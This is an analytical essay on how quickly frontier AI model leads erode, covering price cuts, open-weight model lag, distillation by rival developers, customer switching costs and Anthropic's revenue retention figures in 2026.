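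In three months, Luna's input price had fallen by 90% and Sol's by 60%, while the list price of the top models had not changed. In November, Anthropic released a faster Fable at a lower price, according to Business Today, at a time when some companies were reducing their spending on AI. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-ranked models that month on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so price cuts had reached the best models.

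Some of the largest price cuts have been for cached text, which is priced separately from other input and output. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, and developers store that text and charge much less for reading it again. Anthropic lowered its cached price from $1 to $0.25 when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Woolf says cached text makes up 96 to 99% of the cost of running a coding agent, and concludes that the change cut the total bill by 70 to 75%.

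This seems to confuse tokens with money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured programming agents and found that cached text made up 90 to 94% of their tokens but only 27 to 38% of their cost at the prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. With those token shares and Fable's prices, the cut in the cached price lowers the bill by 20 to 28%. Longer sessions would save more because they reread more text. The same calculation for Sol, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1, gives a fall of about 70%, close to Woolf's 75%.

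Woolf also cites data from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many developers' models. In October its customers paid 43% as much per token as in April, but their total spending was higher.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models have become cheaper to run. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most efficient model and said it was passing on the savings, while OpenAI credited better caching and faster processing. Older data also support lower running costs as an explanation for falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms, and they found that closed models became cheaper only slightly faster than open-weight ones. Sellers of open-weight models have little profit to give up, so shrinking profits probably explain a small part of the price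 decline up to late 2025.

Competition from DeepSeek explains Luna's price cut better than lower running costs do. OpenAI made the cut 34 days after announcing the model, and it is unlikely to have found a way to run it for a fifth of the cost in that time. DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and Luna launched at seven times that price for input and 21 times for output. A chart that OpenAI published with the cut plots models by quality and cost per task, and at its old price Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. By September, GPT-6 Luna's input price was below V4 Flash's.

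DeepSeek may have had the same effect two years earlier. Du's statistical test finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Du interprets the break as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. But OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month, at a sixth of GPT-4's input price, so the timing alone doesn't show whether competition or technology caused the break.

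Tabarrok thinks people overestimate the threat from open models, because the leading developers' costs for any given level of performance are also falling fast. These falling costs help explain how OpenAI could afford to match DeepSeek's prices, but they don't show that OpenAI would have cut its prices without DeepSeek.

Competition for business customers best explains the price cuts to Sol and Opus, which are well above the cheapest tier. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Fortune that businesses were moving to cheaper models and that the two companies were reducing their own ability to profit. Caylent, an AI consultancy, reported that customers were scrutinising what they got for their money. When two sellers cut prices on the same day, each has a reason to pass on savings it would otherwise keep.

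Running costs determine how far a developer can cut prices, and competition determines how much of any saving on those costs reaches customers. Profit margins would show which matters more. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter by about $600 million, according to Business Today, or roughly 3.5% of the quarter's nearly $17 billion in revenue. That figure includes little of the effect of Opus 5.5's lower price, because the model was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter.

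### What a laggard can charge

Roodman finds that the price of a given capability falls by an average of 47% in three months and 72% in six. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a six-month drop of 55 to 68%, while Zhu's market-wide rate implies only about 23%. The faster rates apply to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu's is for the average list price. Real customers are probably somewhere in between, since Demirer and colleagues found many of them paying ten times more for closed models than for open-weight models of the same measured intelligence.

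A developer that has fallen behind and matches these falling prices only keeps its existing customers, because its rivals' prices are falling too. Its running costs may also fall, but that protects its profits more than its revenue. If it had kept up, it would have had a new model to sell at the top price, which in September 2026 was five times the price of GPT-6.1 Sol.

Even the leaders did not keep that premium for long. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra, which came out 26 days earlier at five times the price. In both cases the developer undercut its own best model, so it kept the customers who switched to the cheaper one. A developer that has fallen behind loses the customers who switch unless it cuts its price too.

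If a developer's best model had matched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and the developer had released nothing better over the summer, it could have charged $5 and $30 at first. By the end of September, its customers could get a better model for $2 and $10. To match that price, it would have had to cut its own by 60 to 67% after only three months.

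## How quickly do rivals match a new frontier model?

A developer with the best model can charge the top price only until a rival releases one as good. To measure how long leads last, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score per model. For each model that outscored all earlier ones, it counted the days until the next such model came out.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models reached the top, and the median stay was about seven weeks. The longest of these stays, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

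The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". That count overstates turnover among developers, because a developer often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held the lead for 194 consecutive days. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

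A developer considering a pause needs to know how long its rivals would take to overtake it. The table shows this time, calculated from the same scores.

| Leading model | Released | Score | First rival model to score higher | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
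| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | None by mid-June | |

The median wait in the six completed cases was 63 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. A gap that small means little because the plausible range around each score is about ten points wide. Rivals therefore took less than 63 days to become roughly as good, and probably longer to become clearly better.

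At this pace, a leader that released nothing for six months would lose the lead after about two months and end up about four months behind. Other developers were much further behind. The next table shows how much earlier another model had reached the same score as each developer's best model, counting back from the day the developer released its model and from June 16, 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Lag at release (months) | Lag on June 16, 2026 (months) |
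|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Google nearly matched the leaders in February and was four months behind by June, because it had not released a better model in between.

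### How far behind are open-weight models?

The distance to the best open-weight model also matters, because it limits what a trailing developer can charge. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it randomly redrew the test scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the redraws.

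That test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably being worse. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months. On May 28, for instance, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, more than six months earlier. The average gap of 8 points also amounts to about six months of progress, since the top score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

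Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the increase is small and the newer period is only five months long.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and had it attack simulated company networks, then matched it to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. The finding covers one field and two models, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's average.

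Different tests give different lags even for the same model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was about 4 months behind on AISI's short tasks, nearly 7 months behind on AISI's simulated networks, and about 7 months behind on Epoch AI's scores. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out only 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 is 3.5 points ahead of GLM-5.2.

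Open-weight models used to take longer to match closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracks results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, says the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

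A later test suggests that the gap may be widening again for some skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models. It was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder.

### How rivals catch up

Releasing a new model shows rivals that its approach works, even if the developer explains nothing. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 did not fully match o1-preview on the WeirdML benchmark, but DeepSeek published both the model and its training method, so other developers could start from that method.

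Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta hired researchers from rival companies for a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out the following April and was about four months behind the leaders. Meta was also spending heavily on computing power, so this case doesn't show how much the new staff contributed.

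Followers can also train a model of a given quality with less computing power than the leader needed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored 7 points higher and took about 3.3 trillion trillion. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scored almost the same as GPT-5 and seems to have taken about a seventh of the computation, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. These estimates leave out experiments and failed attempts, some of which a follower can avoid by learning from the leader.

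A follower that waits saves money, but it must sell a model that is already months old. Chip shortages and the cost of experiments limit how far any developer can shorten the wait.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A rival can also distill another developer's model, although most leading developers forbid this in their terms of service.

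The copying developer sends the stronger model many requests in the area it wants to improve, such as programming, and trains its existing model to give similar answers. The stronger model can also supply practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. In some cases the developer asks the stronger model to write out reasoning that would lead to a finished answer, then trains its own model to reason that way.

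Distillation copies how the stronger model responds to the requests that the rival sent. The rival doesn't get the model's parameters, its original training data or the methods that produced it. It learns little about skills it never asked about, and nothing from requests that the stronger model refuses. The rival also needs enough computing power to train a capable model. Distillation therefore helps a rival get close to a model already on sale much more than it helps the rival produce a better one.

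Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three concentrated on what Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive skills, including programming, using software tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start copying within a day of a release, and most of its remaining lag comes from training and testing its own model.

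Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others that month in a memo to a US House committee, according to *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). DeepSeek had not publicly commented on OpenAI's accusations when the article appeared.

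There is less evidence that the copying worked. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and uses distillation to argue that those limits work. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so copying from Claude probably explains little of its progress, though it may have copied more from other models.

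Anthropic's prospectus attributes 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue to companies using its products in ways that break its policies, according to OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs. If that covers the first nine months of the year, it comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. OnlyCFO interprets this use as "primarily" distillation.

The February figures make that interpretation doubtful. At Opus 4.6's prices, $1 buys 40,000 output tokens, far more than most answers need. Even at $1 each, the 16 million exchanges would have brought in $16 million, less than 1% of the lower estimate. Distillation would need to have grown more than fiftyfold to account for most of the total.

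Other forbidden use of Claude, such as by ordinary businesses in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it, could easily be larger than distillation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms or by firms in other countries where it doesn't operate. CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that an executive expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Some of those companies may still buy Claude through resellers. Anthropic's account describes resellers that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

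### Do equal test scores mean equally good models?

Developers can tune models for well-known tests, so a score may make a model look closer to the leaders than customers would find it. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. On its furniture-assembly test, in which models work from photographs, open-weight models trail by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

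AISI's results show a similar difference between short and long tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on short tasks. But it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the largest simulated network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not among the best models at cybersecurity even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a skill or because it loses track of the plan.

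Small differences between models can add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%. If a task has 32 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 52% of the time and the second only 19%. Two models that look almost equal on short tests can therefore perform very differently on the long programming tasks that customers pay most for.

Many customers pay the tenfold premium that Demirer and colleagues found for closed models, which also suggests that scores miss something. Part of that premium may reflect trust, support or the work of switching, so it doesn't prove that closed models do better work. The distillation campaigns suggest that the remaining gap may be in programming and tool use. Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot were both copying these abilities from Claude, even though both had models among the 15 highest-ranked on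 Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in February 2026, according to Liu.

Scores can also mislead about the leading developers, because a developer's scores can keep rising while its customers see it falling behind. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 scored higher still. Yet Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped for a time relative to its rivals'.

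Six or seven months is a better estimate than four of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on long tasks, though the lag is probably closer to three or four months on short, routine requests.

### Will leads get longer?

Leads did not get longer between 2024 and mid-2026. Three models that reached the top in 2024 stayed there for 84, 96 and 98 days. The five models that led between October 2025 and April 2026 stayed there for 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. Developers also began releasing models more often, which shortens each model's time at the top even if the ranking of developers stays the same.

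Some developers now withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers, which prevents rivals without access from distilling them. AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Those models made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skills that AISI had seen. Kimi K3's poor results on hard cybersecurity tasks fit this concern, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain them. A model trained on Claude's public answers would learn little about attacks that Claude refuses to help with.

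Withholding a model protects a developer's technical lead more than its sales, though the developer can recover some of the value by using the private model to train a cheaper public one. Epoch AI's index excludes models without enough public test results, so the gap between the best closed and open-weight models may be larger than the index shows.

Governments can also limit access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the restrictions were lifted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its next-best model, Opus 4.8, scored 2.7 points lower than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. At the recent pace of progress, the shutdown immediately set Anthropic's customers back about two months, although no rival had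 released anything.

Stricter limits could make copying harder, but they also reduce sales. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future rules could require technical access controls, restrict which customers it may serve and narrow its market. Some users also evade the limits. Five months after Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, it reported a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

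AI could lengthen leads more than any of this if it takes over much of the research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and his reading assumes that this will give the company an advantage over its rivals. But faster research doesn't by itself make a lead longer. If a developer's speed depends only on how good its own model is, a rival three months behind will reach each level of ability three months after the leader, then move just as fast as the leader did from there. Its lag stays at three months, however much AI speeds up both of them.

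If AI sped up progress, a three-month lag would still cost more revenue, because the developer would be further behind. If models improve by 1.3 index points a month, a three-month lag leaves a developer about 4 points behind. If AI doubles that pace, the gap is about 8 points. In the earlier two-seller example, doubling the monthly loss of appeal from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the revenue lost to a three-month lag from 15% to 29%.

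The lag itself can grow only if the leader has an advantage that its rivals do not gain when they reach the same level. One such advantage would be more computing power, since a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers. Another would be secrecy, because if AI systems do the work inside one company, fewer people know how it was done and could take that knowledge to a competitor. A leader could also use a private model for its research while rivals have only its public one.

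The top score on the index has risen at a nearly steady pace, by about 15 points a year from April 2024 and by 11 points in the eight and a half months to April 2026, or about 16 points a year. If AI were already speeding up research enough for each improvement to arrive sooner than the last, the pace should have risen more clearly. The scores could hide some acceleration, though, because a point near the top of the scale may be harder to gain than one lower down.

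## What stops customers from switching?

Leads at the frontier last about two months, so a developer that falls behind loses existing revenue only if customers switch quickly over a gap that may soon close. Some customers stay because they still prefer the older model for their work. Others stay because the better model isn't worth the switching costs to them. The two groups look the same in usage data, but the first leaves once a rival does their work better, while switching costs can keep the second even then.

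### Developers on an API

Changing the model behind a piece of software can take a programmer a few minutes. Many companies that host models accept requests in the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the programmer changes an address and a model name. The work that follows is more expensive, because the company has adjusted its prompts to the old model and written code that expects answers in a certain form. It has to rewrite the prompts, repeat its tests and check what real traffic costs. Li, He and colleagues (2026) add in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a host can claim to support a standard format and still return wrong error codes or reject some settings.

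Li and colleagues studied requests to open-weight models through AI Ping, a routing service, in the last quarter of 2025. Customers were still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out, and DeepSeek's newer versions had not fully replaced V3 and R1. They suggest this is likely because a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a company's tests and cost checks. They caution that a snapshot of usage cannot show how fast customers move, because that would require following the same customers over time.

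Anthropic's customers seem to change models much faster. Versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus passage that OnlyCFO quotes. Some of that revenue came from new projects that started on the newest model, but customers must also have moved a lot of existing work. Companies that retest their software several times a year already do much of the work of switching, although moving between two Claude models is probably easier than moving to a rival's.

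Fradkin measured how customers respond to new models, using daily figures for 249 models between January 11 and April 11, 2025. The figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one API. Three important models came out in that period, and usage of each jumped at release and settled within a few weeks.

Fradkin concludes that some new models replace existing ones and others enlarge the market. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while usage of DeepSeek's models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama did not visibly change. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook every comparable model without an obvious fall in their usage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's first model to lead many benchmarks, also grew quickly with no clear loss elsewhere, though at first OpenRouter offered only a free version with usage limits.

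These results are less reassuring for a developer that has fallen behind, because OpenRouter's traffic grew from roughly 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion over the three months. A model whose usage held steady was therefore losing share quickly, even if none of its users left. Fradkin's method also assumes that a release does not bring new people to OpenRouter, but a popular free model might well do so.

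Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more and scored lower on a programming benchmark. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmarks missed, that its brand may have helped, or that programming tools may have worked better with it.

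The technical work of switching is unlikely to explain customers' loyalty on OpenRouter, which removes most of that work by giving them one account, one bill and one request format for every model. Their loyalty must come mainly from preference, habit or prompts they have already tested on a model. Preference would not protect Anthropic once customers found a rival's model better for their own work.

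OpenRouter's users are unlike most of the market. They chose a service designed to make switching easy, and they use it disproportionately for programming and for chatting with fictional characters. More than half the usage comes from outside the United States. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT or other assistants directly, and some large customers such as the coding tool Cursor. OpenRouter's users spent just over $200,000 a day across all developers in April 2025, while Anthropic alone took in an average of about $6.4 million a day in the first half of that year, based on revenue figures from Financial Express. OpenRouter's data therefore probably show how quickly customers switch when little stands in their way, which is faster than average.

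Demirer and colleagues add usage data from Microsoft's Azure, which serves more conventional business customers. They find that a growing share of firms use several models but most concentrate their use on one, which suggests that firms try alternatives without relying on them permanently. One researcher works at Microsoft and another, Fradkin, has worked at Amazon. Both companies sell access to competing models.

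Such concentration means that a developer that falls behind loses revenue in large steps. If each firm tests the alternatives and gives most of its work to the winner, a developer can keep nearly all of a customer's spending for months and then lose nearly all of it at the next comparison. If firms spread their work evenly across suppliers, a slightly worse model would instead lose some of every firm's spending.

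Demirer and colleagues also estimate that in the short run a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%, so customers' spending barely changes. In Bertrand's market of identical products, the same cut would bring in every customer. Something holds customers back, but this estimate can't show how much of this is due to switching costs and how much to real differences between models. It also covers only the short run, and a firm that ignores a price cut this month may rebuild its software next year to use the cheaper model.

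### Which users stay?

For *State of AI*, researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz examined more than 100 trillion tokens of usage. They grouped each model's users by when they started and tracked how long they kept using it. For some models, an early group stayed far longer than the people who arrived later. The researchers attribute this to a good fit between what those users needed and what the model could do when it appeared, and they call it the "Glass Slipper" effect.

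If the study's interpretation is right, the first model to handle a job well gets the most loyal customers, and a developer that matches it months later gets less loyal ones. Falling behind would then do damage that catching up does not repair. The study does not establish this, because early users may simply be people who would have stayed with any model they chose. It also follows individual models, so a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next would count as having left.

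The rest of the study suggests that most users switch easily. Open-weight models grew from a small share of OpenRouter's tokens to about a third by late 2025, and their gains lasted beyond the weeks after each release. Two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight usage in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model held more than about a quarter, and MiniMax had gone from no traffic to a substantial amount in a single quarter. The researchers take this as a sign of "low switching friction" and note that open-weight models without frequent updates tend to lose share. OpenRouter's business is making many models easy to use, so it benefits from the view that customers switch easily.

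Open-weight models' share of Vercel's text traffic, measured in tokens, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending.

That change in traffic could have happened without anyone moving existing work. Suppose Vercel's customers sent 100 tokens in April, 87 of them to closed models. If they kept sending 87 tokens to closed models and put all their new work on open-weight models, the open-weight share would reach half once total traffic had grown by 74%. AI usage was growing fast enough to make that plausible within four months. Customers may therefore have kept difficult work with Anthropic while sending large volumes of simple work to the cheapest acceptable model. That would fit the "good enough" theory better than lock-in or mass departure.

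Price cuts also attract simple work quickly. Less than three weeks after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens used and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Opus 5's input price was 25 times Luna's, so Opus could have brought in more money from far fewer tokens.

### Users of coding agents

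Coding agents read a company's code, edit files and run tests on a programmer's instructions. Some, such as Cline and Roo Code, let the programmer choose a model from a menu, so switching takes seconds. In the week before April 11, 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second about two weeks after its release. Fradkin also found substantial use of DeepSeek's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4.1.

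Those figures are totals for each app's users. Five models can be heavily used in an app even if every programmer sticks to one, so the totals are better evidence that programmers disagree about which model is best than that any one programmer uses several. Gemini's free version may also have encouraged people to try it.

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harder to leave, because each developer built its agent around its own models. According to Sacra, Claude Code users can write Skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts, and connect the agent to outside tools and data. A team that switches has to move its instructions, set up those connections again and get used to a different way of working. But it should be able to reuse many of its connections with any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic created for connecting models to other software.

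Subscriptions add a small barrier. Claude's Max plans cost $100 or $200 a month for a larger usage allowance, and a programmer who also wants to use Codex heavily has to pay for both. That may discourage occasional switching, but $200 a month is little compared with a programmer's salary, so an employer would pay it for a noticeably better agent.

The company that makes the tool can also change the model without its users doing anything. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. Cursor's users keep the same editor, while money that used to go to Anthropic or OpenAI can stay with Cursor. A programmer's loyalty to a tool therefore protects the model developer only if the developer owns the tool.

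Coding customers probably stay more out of preference than because of switching costs. The evidence is thin because Fradkin's data do not cover Cursor and end in April 2025, when Claude Code was new and OpenAI had not yet released Codex. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which is better, but it gives no figures.

### Large firms

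Switching suppliers takes more work for a large firm than for its programmers. Its security staff have to check how the new supplier handles data, its lawyers have to agree terms, and someone has to connect the model to internal systems and train employees. Some roll-outs are very large. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra.

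A firm does most of this work only once per supplier. Once it has approved both Anthropic and OpenAI, it can move spending between them without approving either again, so the barrier protects an established developer against newcomers much more than against its main rival. Cloud providers lower this barrier further, because their customers can move to a competing model without opening a new account. They can also steer customers away from a developer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favour their own models and that they can see its prices and commercial terms, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026).

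Firms that prepare to switch can do it quickly. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. Teams that had planned for losing any model "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble", according to Jan Karstens, technology chief of the software company Avantra, in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). This is one executive's impression, and unprepared teams could switch to another Claude model without leaving Anthropic.

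ITPro also reports a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other companies' products. In the poll, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, and 27% said they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations. Zapier stands to gain if companies worry about depending on a single supplier. The 47% figure also concerns a sudden loss of service, but customers of a developer that falls behind would have months to plan their move.

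Long contracts would hold customers more firmly, but Anthropic has few of them. Kahn reports that much of its revenue comes from contracts without long-term commitments, which let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts on multi-year deals that cannot be cancelled and set a minimum spend. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

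The prospectus reports those commitments as remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue that Anthropic has not yet earned. They rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June 2026 to $13.8 billion at the end of September, but sales grew faster. Based on Sacra's quarterly revenue figures, the June total equaled 93% of revenue for the quarter just ended, and the September total equaled 81%. At the $71 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported for the end of September, $13.8 billion is about ten weeks of sales.

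Many buyers do not want long contracts. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make "a three- or five-year bet" on a supplier, because a competitor could jump ahead. *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the research firm Forrester, advises corporate buyers to resist long-term contracts to limit lock-in.

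Falling prices support that advice. Suppose a customer agrees to a fixed price 20% below the market price, and market prices for the same capability then fall by 40% a year, the rate Zhu estimated. The market price drops to the customer's price after about five months, and the customer overpays for the rest of the contract. A contract that sets the price 20% below the current list price avoids this problem but still stops the customer from moving its minimum spend to a better model.

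Anthropic's largest customers have the most reason to switch. Its five biggest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $185 million a month each. If one of them could cut its bill by 10% by switching suppliers, it would recover a $10 million migration cost in 16 days. A customer spending $100,000 a year would need six years to recover a $60,000 migration cost from the same 10% saving. Larger customers cost more to migrate, but the cost probably grows more slowly than the bill, so switching costs protect revenue from small customers better than revenue from large ones.

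Two customers together brought in 24% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but by the first half of 2026 each was below 10%, while a third had reached 11%, according to OnlyCFO. The first two did not necessarily spend less. Each paid Anthropic roughly $550 million in 2025, and could have paid nearly three times that in the first half of 2026 and still been below 10% of revenue, or $1.6 billion.

Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra, which cites Forbes. So a company can switch much of its model spending even when its whole product depends on a model. But competing with its supplier gave Spellbook an unusually strong motive to switch. The larger shift of business customers between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is better evidence of how firms respond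 to a better model.

### What does net revenue retention of 900% mean?

One figure in Anthropic's prospectus seems to contradict all this. The company's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, so customers who together had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending $900. Snowflake, a data company known for fast growth, had about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026). Before the filing, PitchBook analysts (2026) had estimated 140% to 170% for Anthropic.

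Anthropic calculates the figure as follows, according to the definition that OnlyCFO quotes:

net revenue retention = revenue in the latest three months from customers who also paid in the same three months a year earlier ÷ what those customers paid then

The calculation includes any customer who paid at least $1 in the earlier period, except subscribers to Claude Pro and Max. Anthropic says it excludes them because they pay a fixed price, so their spending cannot expand or contract in the way the metric is meant to capture. Protos objects that this hides how many of them cancel. Including them would almost certainly lower the figure.

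Customers who leave reduce net revenue retention, but increased spending by those who stay can more than offset the loss. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 last year. If 40 leave and the other 60 now pay $15 each, revenue from the group is $900 and net revenue retention is 900%. Gross revenue retention, which counts losses but not growth, would be 60%.

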